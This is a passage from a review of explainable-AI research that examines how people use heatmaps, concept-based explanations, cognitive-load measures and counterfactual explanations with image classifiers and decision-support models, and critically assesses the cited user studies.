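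Qi and colleagues then compared the gaze patterns with heatmaps for a standard image classifier. They used Grad-CAM and two versions of RISE, which hides random parts of an image and credits pixels whose absence lowers the probability of the chosen class. The second version corrected for random hiding not covering all pixels equally. All three kinds of heatmap matched people's gaze better during explanation than during naming, and matched explorative viewers best. Corrected RISE matched gaze most closely, followed by ordinary RISE and then Grad-CAM.

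The researchers suggest that RISE does well because people also explain things by pointing to visible causes. A control comparison makes this less convincing. A simple outline of the object, drawn by people, matched the gaze of explorative explainers better than Grad-CAM did and about as well as ordinary RISE, and only corrected RISE did better than the outline. Much of the similarity may therefore come from gaze and heatmaps both being concentrated on the object.

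Even a perfect match between a heatmap and human gaze would show plausibility, not faithfulness. A network can process the whole picture at once, while a person takes it in through a series of glances, so we have no reason to expect them to use the same regions. If a network relies on a watermark, a faithful heatmap should differ from human gaze. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) sensibly examines faithfulness and plausibility separately.

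### What heatmaps do to performance

Müller reviewed 68 studies published between 2016 and 2024 on how heatmaps affect people's performance with image classifiers and similar systems. Forty-seven compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They don't measure how large the effects were.

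How much heatmaps helped depended more on the task than on the type of heatmap. They helped most when people had to find faults in the AI. In two studies, for instance, people who saw heatmaps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale and more willing to recommend a sound one, although they did not reject the biased model completely. Heatmaps did not help people predict which species the AI would choose when it confused two similar species of fox. The maps probably highlighted almost the same areas whether the AI was right or wrong, so people could not use them to tell the two cases apart.

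Results were worse when people had to classify the images themselves. Heatmaps rarely helped with everyday objects, similar bird species or medical scans. In one medical study, they improved diagnosis when the disease was present but led doctors to diagnose it in images where it was absent. The clearest exception was that people who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test.

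The task also affected when heatmaps helped. People judging the AI benefited mainly when it was wrong, because the map could reveal an odd reason for its answer, while people judging the image benefited only when the AI was right, because the map could direct them to useful features.

Badly distorted maps usually did little damage. Müller argues that a map's accuracy cannot matter much in a task that does not depend on location. A separate experiment by Müller, Reindel and colleagues, reported in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024), supports this. Participants had to find faults, a task in which location is essential. Müller reports that they performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation, and that these highlights did more harm than any other type of AI error. The experiment also suggested that highlights can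 discourage people from analysing the image themselves. Stimulus-driven attention would make this worse, because a bright highlight in the wrong place competes with the real fault.

The evidence behind the review is uneven. Müller did not exclude weak studies, and only 53 per cent of the 68 studies reported statistical tests. At least 62 per cent relied on laypeople as participants. Few researchers have recorded whether users look at the heatmap while deciding. *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (Haslgrübler, 2025) reports an eye-tracking study of this question, but it had only ten participants, divided between a group with heatmaps and a group without. A sample that small could show only a very large difference between the groups.

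### The CUE model and its experiment

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, place the visual design of a heatmap within a larger account called Cognitive Understanding of Explanations (CUE). CUE pairs three properties of an explanation with three mental processes in its reader. The acronym is unrelated to cues in the sense of nameable properties.

| Property of the explanation | Process in the user | A good example and a poor one | Measure in the experiment |
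|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Perception | Red against blue with sharp edges; pale yellow on white | Effort |
| Readability | Comprehension | A decision tree of five layers or fewer; one with more than 20 branches | Confidence |
| Interpretability | Interpretation | Telling a refused applicant how much more income she needed; saying that the output reflects patterns in the input | Whether the user judges the AI's answer correctly |

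On this account, the user's goals direct her attention to parts of the display, which she perceives more easily if they are legible. She then uses what she knows about reading heatmaps to form a mental picture of the explanation. Finally, she uses her knowledge of the subject and the model to work out what the explanation means. Difficulty at an early stage should carry over to later ones. Labarta and colleagues admit that real users may go back and forth between stages or simply guess.

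Their experiment varied only the colour scale. They recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, in March 2025. Seventy-eight reported a visual impairment (colour blindness for 55, low vision or another problem for 23). Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps from one of three attribution methods: layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM or LIME. Everyone saw all three colour scales. BWR runs from blue through white to red, Coolwarm is a softer blue-to-red scale, and Cividis was created for people with colour-deficient vision. For each image, participants judged whether the AI's prediction was correct, then rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could use the explanation.

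Participants' mean accuracy was 0.514, or about 8.2 of 16 answers. Guessing would have given 0.50, since the question had two possible answers and the published averages imply that the AI was right about half the time. If the other scores are read in the usual way, participants accepted about 70 per cent of the AI's correct predictions and 67 per cent of its wrong ones. The heatmaps gave them almost no ability to tell the two apart, yet their mean confidence was 73 per cent.

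Visually impaired participants performed about as well as the others but reported lower confidence, more effort and less efficiency. The table gives the size of each gap as a rank-biserial correlation. Zero means no difference between the groups, and 1 means every unimpaired participant gave a more favourable rating than every impaired one.

| Gap between impaired and unimpaired users | BWR | Cividis | Coolwarm |
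|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Effort | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Efficiency | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Labarta and colleagues expected Cividis to narrow the gaps, but the gaps were wider with Cividis than with BWR. They conclude that colour scales significantly affect people's experience and that accessible colours can make matters worse. Their published tests do not establish this, because each test compares impaired with unimpaired users on one colour scale and none compares one colour scale with another.

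The p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are also inconsistent with the stated group sizes. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. With 377 people in one group and 78 in the other, the Cividis gap in confidence should give a p-value below one in a billion. The paper reports 0.0016, which would fit a sample about a quarter of that size. If those results come from a smaller sample, the wider gaps could partly reflect who was in that sample.

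Labarta and colleagues also say that the results validated the model's sequence of stages. This claim is much too strong, because they never varied readability or interpretability and so cannot show that either property has the effect proposed in CUE. Their evidence for the sequence is that impaired users reported more effort and less confidence. But people with poor sight may feel less confident in any visual task, and confidence in a judgement could just as well belong to interpretation as to comprehension. Hsiao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Roadmap of Designing Cognitive Metrics for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that self-reports and objective measures of the same mental process do not always agree, and recommend objective measures where possible.

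The comparable task performance does not support the claim. If poor legibility hinders perception, and this hinders comprehension and then interpretation, impaired users should have judged the AI less accurately. They did not, which appears to count against CUE's sequence. The task may have been too hard to reveal a difference, since nobody can do much worse than guessing, but in that case the experiment could not have confirmed the sequence either. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the task, the heatmap format or the attribution methods may explain the low scores.

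The study does give some evidence that people with visual impairments find heatmaps more effortful to use. A proper test of CUE would need to vary legibility, readability and interpretability separately, and use a task that people can perform well above chance. It could measure legibility directly by asking people to point to the most strongly highlighted area before they say anything about the AI.

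## Organisation of raw features into cues and concepts

A heatmap shows readers where to look, but they must work out for themselves what is there. People do this without noticing when they look at the world. According to *Toward human-level concept learning* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2023), the visual system builds up an image from simple elements such as edges, and people group the resulting segments into objects.

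Grouping matters because working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, is small. Its limit applies to chunks, which are groups that a person handles as single items. The digits 106619451989 are twelve items for someone who reads them one by one, but three for someone who spots the years 1066, 1945 and 1989. Mayer estimates that working memory holds five to seven chunks, so the amount of information it can hold depends on how much each chunk contains.

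A pixel-level attribution gives every pixel in an image a score, which means 50,176 scores for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers. Displaying the scores as colours helps, because the eye merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches. But this groups the pixels by position, and the reader needs to know what they mean. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the problem as translating between the pixels and neurons a network computes with and the concepts people think in, such as stripes.

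Concept-based explanations, also on Longo and colleagues' agenda, attempt this translation. One photograph can show how the main methods differ. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), a network correctly identifies a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. An ordinary heatmap marks the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape mattered, or how much the feathers contributed.

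### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues let an analyst define a concept by giving examples of it. Suppose she wants to know whether dots matter to a finished bird classifier. She would take four steps:

1. Collect some pictures of dotted things and some random pictures. In one of the team's tests, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer, meaning how strongly each neuron responds.
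3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the dotted pictures, is the concept activation vector.
4. Run the flicker photograph through the network and calculate how the score for "Northern Flicker" would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

The last step uses the formula

S = ∇h(a) · v

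where a is the list of activations for the photograph, h is the class score that the network computes from them, ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length one. Take an invented layer of only two neurons, with ∇h = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The result is positive, so making the activations more "dotted" would raise the flicker score.

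The analyst then repeats the calculation for other flicker photographs. If S is positive for 45 out of 50, the concept's score for the class is 0.9. Because the score ignores the size of S, a concept that barely affects the output could still get 0.9. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so the team typically refits each concept 500 times against different random pictures. They discard a concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

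To check the method, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of which were wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture, and the concept scores closely matched the results. Fifty online workers used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. However, the workers never saw the concept scores, so the experiment supports the method's faithfulness but does not show whether people would understand concept scores better than heatmaps.

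### Concept bottleneck models

A concept activation vector probes a network that may never have learned the concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts into the model itself. The first part, g, takes the photograph x and scores every concept on a fixed list. The second part, f, receives only those scores, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For birds, the list has 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the model classifies each photograph as one of 200 species.

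Given the flicker, such a model might detect the dots and the black eye, miss the red stripe, and name a different woodpecker. A user who notices the stripe can correct the stripe's score, and f recalculates the species. If the answer changes to "Northern Flicker", the user also learns that the missing stripe caused the mistake.

The method needs training pictures with concept labels, which are expensive, and it can reduce accuracy. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds, against 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, the best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Software made these corrections by filling in the recorded values, without a radiologist, and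 Koh and colleagues acknowledge that only careful human studies could show whether a doctor and the model would do better together.

### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat and colleagues' method requires no example pictures of a chosen concept and no concept labels. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network. During this pass, they block all but one channel in a chosen layer. A channel is one of the pattern-detecting grids that Grad-CAM also uses. The relevance that passes through the remaining channel forms a heatmap of where its pattern mattered, and the sum of that heatmap measures how much the pattern contributed to the answer.

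To help identify the pattern, the software searches a collection of pictures for those in which the channel contributed most to a prediction, and crops them to the relevant parts. A person then looks at the crops and names the pattern. Earlier methods chose the pictures that activated the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues object that a channel can respond strongly to something that the rest of the network does not use.

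For the flicker, they found channels that they named "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head, "dots" on the torso, and "elongated dots and stripes" on the wings. The dots contributed most, but the ordinary heatmap had highlighted the head, probably because the relevance of the dots was spread thinly over a large area. The analysis also showed that the network used a strip of red in the tail.

| Method | Who chooses the concepts | What it can show about the flicker |
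|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vector | The analyst, by collecting examples | Whether more "dottedness" would raise the score, for this bird or for flickers in general |
| Concept bottleneck model | The designer, before training | Which listed concepts the model detected, and how the answer changes if a user corrects one |
| Concept relevance propagation | Nobody in advance; a person names the patterns that the software finds | Which patterns contributed, how much, and where |

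Researchers who study large language models also find features first and name them afterwards. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations using only a few features at a time from a very large set. People, or another language model, then read the passages that activate a feature most and suggest a name. The set has to be large because a network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. As a result, one neuron often helps represent several features.

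*XAI2Brain* (2026) lists superposition and unstable explanations among the unsolved problems in this area, and describes extending concept relevance propagation to large language models as still open. Achtibat and colleagues' objection that a feature can be active without affecting the answer also applies to names based on the strongest activations. Even if the names are accurate, a list of thousands of features is no easier to hold in mind than a list of pixels.

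### Counting cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on limited working memory. Designers usually try to reduce it by showing fewer features, without measuring how much load remains. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) expressed cognitive load as a number that software can calculate for a chart.

A sparse linear model that predicts house prices gives each factor one weight, which a chart can show as a bar. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each factor its own curve, so the price might rise steeply with the number of rooms and then level off. A GAM is usually more accurate, but its explanation fills a whole page with line graphs. COGAM (Cognitive-GAM) combines the two by keeping curves for some factors, using bars for others and leaving out the rest.

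To count the load, Abdul and colleagues rely on earlier findings that readers break a line into chunks where its trend reverses. A curve with three turning points therefore has four chunks. The total is

load = C + αL + βB

where C is the number of chunks in all the curves, L is the number of straight-line graphs, B is the number of bars, and α and β are weights. The team estimated the weights by timing 305 people as they studied and memorised charts, and published α = 1.83 and β = 0.686. With these values, a chart with a four-chunk curve, a two-chunk curve and three bars has a load of about 8.1.

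The published value of β seems to be a mistake. In the team's equation for reading time, a bar adds 0.048 and a curve chunk 0.039, which makes β about 1.23 and the load of the same chart about 9.7. Bars still take less time to read than straight-line graphs, so the decision to use them is still justified, but the published weight understates their load. The equation also explains only about a third of the variation in reading times (on a logarithmic scale). When the number of curved graphs stayed the same, extra chunks went with slightly shorter reading times. The number of chunks per curve hardly varied, so the experiment was a poor test of whether turning points are the right thing to count.

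The software trades load against accuracy by dropping the factors that are least informative about the price, straightening the curves that are already nearly straight, and smoothing the others. Each combination of these changes produces a chart with its own load and accuracy at predicting real prices, and the designer chooses among them. On two of four datasets, some of these charts were about as accurate as the full set of curves, with about the same load as the bars. On another dataset, the charts with less load were also less accurate.

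The main user study compared a COGAM chart with a chart that had only bars and one that had a full set of curves. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the study, 398 passed a test of chart reading, though the published group sizes add up to only 381. Each participant studied one chart and redrew parts of it from memory. Then, looking at the chart again, they worked out how much the predicted price would change if one factor changed, which is a form of forward simulation.

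People with the COGAM chart read it as quickly and remembered it as well as people with the bars did, and they did better at both than people with the full curves. But people with the full curves calculated price changes most accurately, followed by those with COGAM and then those with the bars. One COGAM user complained that the bars left them "doing a large portion of the math". All the groups rated the mental effort about equally high, at almost 6 out of 7.

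Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with a lower load help people form more accurate mental models. This held for what participants remembered, but when they could look at the explanation, the chart with the highest load produced the best answers. A loan officer would normally have the explanation on her screen, so the second result matters more to her. Nearly four in five people did not pass the chart test, so the findings also provide little evidence about a typical loan applicant.

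Practice may also change the cognitive load. *Incremental XAI* (2024) objects that COGAM reduces the load of each explanation separately and does not account for people's ability to build up knowledge. An officer who sees the same curve for debt every day may come to read it as a single chunk, even if it bends many times.

### Studies of people using concepts

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether concepts help people find a fault in a model. They trained one image classifier to rely on a thick black border around the picture and another to ignore it. Online workers, 25 for each type of explanation, judged whether the border had affected a prediction. Workers shown concept relevance propagation noticed the border's influence 89 per cent of the time and correctly ruled it out 73 per cent of the time, compared with 75 and 53 per cent for Grad-CAM, the best of the four ordinary heatmaps.

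The same workers rated the concept explanations as the least clear. The group that saw heatmaps from a method called integrated gradients performed worst but was the most confident, at about 77 per cent. Researchers who measured only preferences would have picked the wrong method. However, the participants knew which fault to look for, and an unexpected one would be harder to find.

Two more recent studies measured decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 skin specialists each diagnosed ten images with help from a bottleneck model that was right about 70 per cent of them. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Some saw only its suggestions, while others also saw the concepts it had detected, such as the total value of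 their cards. Some could also change the concept scores.

Concept explanations led people to agree with the model more but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust and admit that the trust was sometimes misplaced. With about 13 players in each of eight groups, the study could have detected only a large improvement. Only 7 of the 12 specialists, and 23 of the 52 players who had the option, ever used the controls to change a concept.

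The largest study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), had 705 participants across two experiments. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the second, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each participant classified ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly. The researchers limited the model to six concepts to keep cognitive load down.

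| Support in the email experiment | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The model's answer | 81% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% |
| The answer and concepts that the user could change | 83% |

The differences among the three groups with AI support were not statistically significant. But concepts seemed to help when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer. Appropriate reliance requires this kind of improvement, though the result only just reached significance.

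Bogani and colleagues conclude from both experiments that showing concepts with an answer can be better than showing the answer alone, particularly when users can change the concepts. The benefit appeared only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and actively used the controls. The last condition is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to use the controls, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

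None of these three studies asked people to predict the model's answers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats being able to do so as a minimal requirement, on the grounds that an explanation that fails such a simple test is unlikely to improve real decisions. Because this test, known as forward simulation, is difficult to run with people at scale, *ConSim* (2025) has language models read the concept explanations and predict the outputs instead. The language models ranked explanation methods consistently. But they do not have people's limited working memory, so they could easily rank highly a long list of concepts that would overwhelm a human reader.

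### Concepts that fit badly

A clear concept explanation can still omit information the model used. Suppose the payslip checker has concepts for font, spacing and alignment, but most forgeries are recognisable only by a wrong tax code. A strict bottleneck model cannot use the tax code, so it misses those forgeries. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a side channel that lets other information from the picture reach the answer directly, much as the internal summary does in Zhang and Lim's RexNet. This can restore accuracy, but the officer then sees only some of the reasons. Correcting "font" may also fail to change the verdict, because the side channel could carry information about the font too.

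An analyst using concept activation vectors can miss any concept she does not think to test. In the caption experiment, testing only concepts from the pictures would not have revealed that a network was using the captions. Concept relevance propagation is better at finding concepts the analyst did not expect. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to a network that had identified a photograph of a safe, and found that several channels responded to a watermark. One of those channels also helped the network to recognise whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs often carried similar watermarks.

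But the name "watermark" only partly fitted that channel, which also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, both of which are good evidence. An engineer who trusted the name and deleted the channel might make the network worse at recognising pumas. In another case, a single label would have hidden a distinction that the network was using. Several channels all seemed to mean "buttons", but the ones for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for keyboard keys did the reverse.

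The meanings of names that the designer chooses in advance can also drift. Koh and colleagues trained some bottleneck models to learn the concepts and the final answer together. When they gave the concepts too little weight in training on the X-rays, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased its errors. The score labelled "bone spur" no longer quite matched what a radiologist means by the term. Checking whether correcting the scores improves the answer is therefore a useful test of the labels.

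An accurate label may still not suit the reader. The skin model's concepts came from two dermatologists and include "plaque" and "scale", which a patient might associate with teeth and fish. A dermatologist can treat each term as one chunk, while a patient needs a definition and perhaps a picture. Furby and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of reader on the same task, so their study cannot show how much this matters. They cite earlier research in which people chose widely varying concepts for the same samples, and a model using those concepts performed worse than one using concepts it had identified itself.

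Experts can also disagree with a model about what a concept implies. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades eye damage from diabetes and found that it gave weight to a type of aneurysm when assigning the mildest grade of disease. Doctors associate that sign with a more serious grade, and the network often rated mild cases as moderate. The specialist who saw the result wanted to reduce the weight the network gave to the sign. A patient without this medical knowledge would have had no reason to object to the same explanation.

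## Interpretation by similarity and contrast

Psychologists have two main theories of what people compare cues with in the interpretation stage, and the choice between them affects which examples an explanation should show.

### Averages and remembered cases

In prototype theory, people summarize each category as roughly the average of the members they have encountered, and assign a new case to the category whose average it most resembles. Zhang and Lim's cat example works this way, because the viewer recalls typical features. In exemplar theory, people store individual cases instead, and add up the new case's similarity to the remembered members of each category.

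The two theories often predict the same answer, but they differ when a category contains very different kinds of members. Suppose genuine payslips have a letter spacing of 10, and forgers use two programs equally often, one with a spacing of 6 and the other with 14 (invented figures). The average forgery has a spacing of 10, the same as a genuine payslip. A loan officer who relied on averages could not classify a new payslip with a spacing of 14, because it is equally far from both averages. An officer who remembered individual payslips would notice that it matched several earlier forgeries.

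A designer who follows prototype theory would show one typical member of each category. This takes little space and works well when the members vary around a single type, but here the "typical" forgery would look genuine. A designer who follows exemplar theory would show the stored cases closest to the new one, which gives the reader more to look at. Buçinca and colleagues did this with their four similar plates of food.

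A system can also explain a result by showing the closest cases from the other category. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) considers an app that tells drinkers whether they are over the legal limit for driving. If a drinker is over the limit, the app could show a similar person who was also over it or a similar person who was under it. The paper argues for the second option, because the difference between the two people shows what the result depends on and what the drinker could do about it, such as stopping for 30 minutes. This works only if the two people differ in very few ways. If the other person was also heavier and had eaten dinner, the drinker cannot tell which difference mattered. When no suitable case exists, the system has to generate one, as Zhang and Lim's does with voice clips.

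### How people read a heatmap

People may also make comparisons when the explanation contains no examples. Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that viewers compare an AI's heatmap with the one they would have drawn themselves. Before seeing the heatmap, they expect the AI to decide as they would. The researchers base this on evidence that people initially assume strangers share their beliefs and preferences, and that they treat computers as social agents. The heatmap then changes this expectation according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

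P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

where x is the picture, e is the heatmap and c is a label that the AI may have chosen. P(c | x) is the viewer's belief before she sees the heatmap, and P(c | e, x) is her belief afterwards. The term p(e | c, x) expresses how likely she would have been to give this heatmap as her own explanation for label c. The sum covers every label on offer, so that her beliefs add up to 1.

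The theory calculates that term from similarity:

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ(1 − s))

where s is the similarity between the AI's heatmap and the viewer's own map for label c. To find s, multiply the two maps pixel by pixel, add up the products, and divide by the square root of each map's sum of squares. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap.

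The exponential comes from a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. Under this law, people's tendency to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls approximately exponentially as the psychological distance between them grows. Someone who was ill after eating a mushroom will avoid others that look almost identical, be less wary of those that look somewhat different, and eat a carrot without hesitation. The number λ sets how steeply the curve falls and is the only part of the theory that the researchers adjust to fit their data.

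In one of their trials, people expected the AI to label a picture "toaster", but it chose "quill". The following example uses invented figures and divides such a picture into a metal box, a thin curved shape and the background. The viewer would mark only the box to explain "toaster" and only the thin shape to explain "quill". The AI's heatmap gives the box 0.75, the thin shape 1 and the background 0. In this example, λ is 10. λ also multiplies the whole expression for both labels, but this factor cancels, so the table omits it.

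| Step | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the heatmap | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Similarity of the heatmap to the viewer's own | 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6 | 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 |
| exp(−10 × (1 − similarity)) | 0.018 | 0.135 |
| Belief multiplied by the line above | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Belief after the heatmap | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The viewer was at first fairly confident that the AI's answer was "toaster" but now thinks "quill" is more likely. If the heatmap had marked the box and the thin shape equally, the two similarities would have been the same and her belief would not have changed.

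A heatmap that marked only the background would not have changed it either, because it overlaps with neither of her own maps. Such a heatmap may well convince her that the model is faulty if it highlights a watermark, but the theory covers only how people predict the AI's answer. Looking for faults is a different task, and heatmaps helped most with that task in the studies that Müller reviewed.

### Testing the theory

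Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures, of which a standard image classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants saw each picture with the correct label and a wrong one, and chose the one they thought the AI had given. Forty-one people saw only the pictures, and 46 also saw heatmaps. Another 137 people supplied the human maps by outlining the regions that mattered for one label or the other.

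The published regression gives these averages for how often people predicted the AI's answer correctly:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 33% | 47% |
| When the AI was right | 86% | 83% |

Without heatmaps, people chose the correct label 73 per cent of the time. The researchers think people projected their own answers onto the AI, but people may simply have believed that AI systems are usually right. Heatmaps helped people anticipate the AI's mistakes, but people still did slightly worse than a coin toss. On 33 of the 89 pictures, the heatmap made their predictions worse.

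The theory reproduced this pattern without information about which of the AI's answers were wrong. Across the 89 pictures, the rank correlation between the accuracy it predicted and people's actual accuracy was .86. The data also supported all six preregistered hypotheses, which did not include this correlation. The correlation probably makes the theory look more accurate than it is, because the "before" beliefs in the formula came from real people's answers about the same pictures. A prediction that ignored the heatmaps would probably also have correlated with the results.

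A better test came from altering parts of the theory. The team fitted each version to 88 pictures, predicted people's answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every picture. They then measured the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a label.

| Change to the theory | Increase in squared error (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Ignore the heatmap and keep the first belief | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.024) |
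| Replace cosine similarity with the total difference between pixels | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.010) |
| Replace Shepard's law with a curve that does not fall steadily | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) |

Every change made the predictions worse. Using the wrong curve worsened them about as much as ignoring the heatmap, which is good evidence for the steady decline in Shepard's law. The measure of similarity mattered less. Yang and colleagues say that cosine similarity compares features, which they consider more natural for people than comparing pixels, but their formula also works pixel by pixel. The experiment therefore does not show that people compare heatmaps by nameable cues.

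The theory predicts a group's average answer to each picture, so individuals may reason differently. It is also laborious to use, because people have to draw maps for every picture and label. Yang and colleagues hope that software will eventually approximate these drawings.

### Why people ask contrastive questions

If people expect the AI to answer as they would, a different answer will surprise them. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists surprise among the triggers that make people want an explanation, and connects it with the question of why the system did not do something else. The answer the person expected becomes the alternative in their question. An applicant who was sure of getting a loan asks why the bank did not approve it, while one who expected a refusal may not ask anything.

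A contrast is useful only to someone who already knows what is normal. Hoffman and colleagues warn that without this knowledge, examples of failure may frustrate people and make them distrust the system. A new loan officer who has never noticed how payslips are spaced learns little from hearing that a payslip would have passed with standard spacing. She may need to see a typical payslip first, as prototype theory would suggest.

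Bad outcomes prompt similar thoughts. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026), a review of research on the imagination, gives the example of a student who fails an exam, thinks that she would have passed if she had socialised less, and resolves to socialise less next term. A refused applicant is in much the same position, which is one reason to expect counterfactual explanations to suit her.

### How people understand "if" and "because"

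The applicant could be given a counterfactual explanation, that she would have received the loan if she had asked for less, or a causal one, that the bank refused because she asked for so much. The two can contain nearly the same information, but Byrne argues that people represent them differently. People who hear the counterfactual think of two possibilities from the start, the smaller loan that the bank would have approved and the larger one that it refused, while people who hear the causal explanation initially think only of what happened.

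Some of the evidence comes from an eye-tracking study in which participants looked at four images while listening to a story about a flower shop. When they heard that if there had been roses, there would have been lilies, their eyes moved within a few hundred milliseconds from a picture of both flowers to the same picture crossed out, and then back and forth between them. When they heard that if there are roses, then there are lilies, they mostly looked at the flowers.

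Thinking of both possibilities helps people draw some conclusions. People who are told that the machine would have stopped if Abi had pressed the button, and that it did not stop, readily infer that she did not press it. Far fewer infer this when the first statement is instead "if Abi pressed the button, the machine stopped". But holding two possibilities in mind uses more working memory, and people writing a fictional diary entry volunteered far more causal explanations than counterfactual ones.

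People also choose different content for counterfactuals and causal explanations. In one experiment that Byrne describes, a woman can win chocolates by solving a sum in her head within 30 seconds. She picks one of two envelopes, finds a hard sum inside, and fails. Asked how it might have turned out differently, participants mostly said she could have chosen the other envelope. Asked why it happened, they mentioned the time limit or her weak arithmetic as often as things within her control. A counterfactual like the ones people produce would involve something a loan applicant can change, even if a smaller change elsewhere would also have got her the loan.

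### Experiments with counterfactual explanations

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested whether counterfactuals help people predict an AI's decisions. They gave 127 people a simulated app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, based on their weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had eaten. In the first phase, participants predicted the app's decision for 40 drinkers, and after each prediction saw the correct answer with an explanation. In the second, they judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations. One group received counterfactuals, for example that a drinker called John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. Another received causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group was told only that he was over the limit.

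| | Counterfactual | Causal | Decision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (summed ratings) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (summed ratings) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People made more correct predictions with counterfactuals than with the decision alone, but not significantly more than with causal explanations. They rated counterfactuals well above causal explanations for satisfaction and trust. Neither group's ratings differed significantly from the control group's, so it is hard to tell whether people liked the counterfactuals or disliked the causal explanations. The causal explanations may have seemed pointless because they repeated a figure already on the screen, while the counterfactuals added a new one.

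The type of feature made more difference than the type of explanation. By the second phase, people had improved at judging the effects of the two-valued features, gender and a full stomach, but not those of weight, units or time. This happened in all three groups, so practice seems a likelier cause than the explanations. Warren and colleagues suggest that a bank customer may understand advice to move her credit score from "bad" to "good" better than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. They did not test this wording, and it would leave her unsure how much her score has to rise.

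Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, made the two kinds of explanation more alike by removing the exact figures, so that a counterfactual mentioned "fewer units" and a causal explanation "many units". They also added an unfamiliar subject, an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, which used the drinking data under technical names. In their first experiment, 177 people rated the explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the AI's decisions on 16 new ones. Participants again found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no better with them. Accuracy was 66 per cent for drinking and 56 per cent for chemicals, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

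In the second experiment, another 173 people imagined being the person described in each new case and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time the counterfactual group agreed with the AI more often. Celar and Byrne had expected this because people mostly use counterfactuals to think about their own choices.

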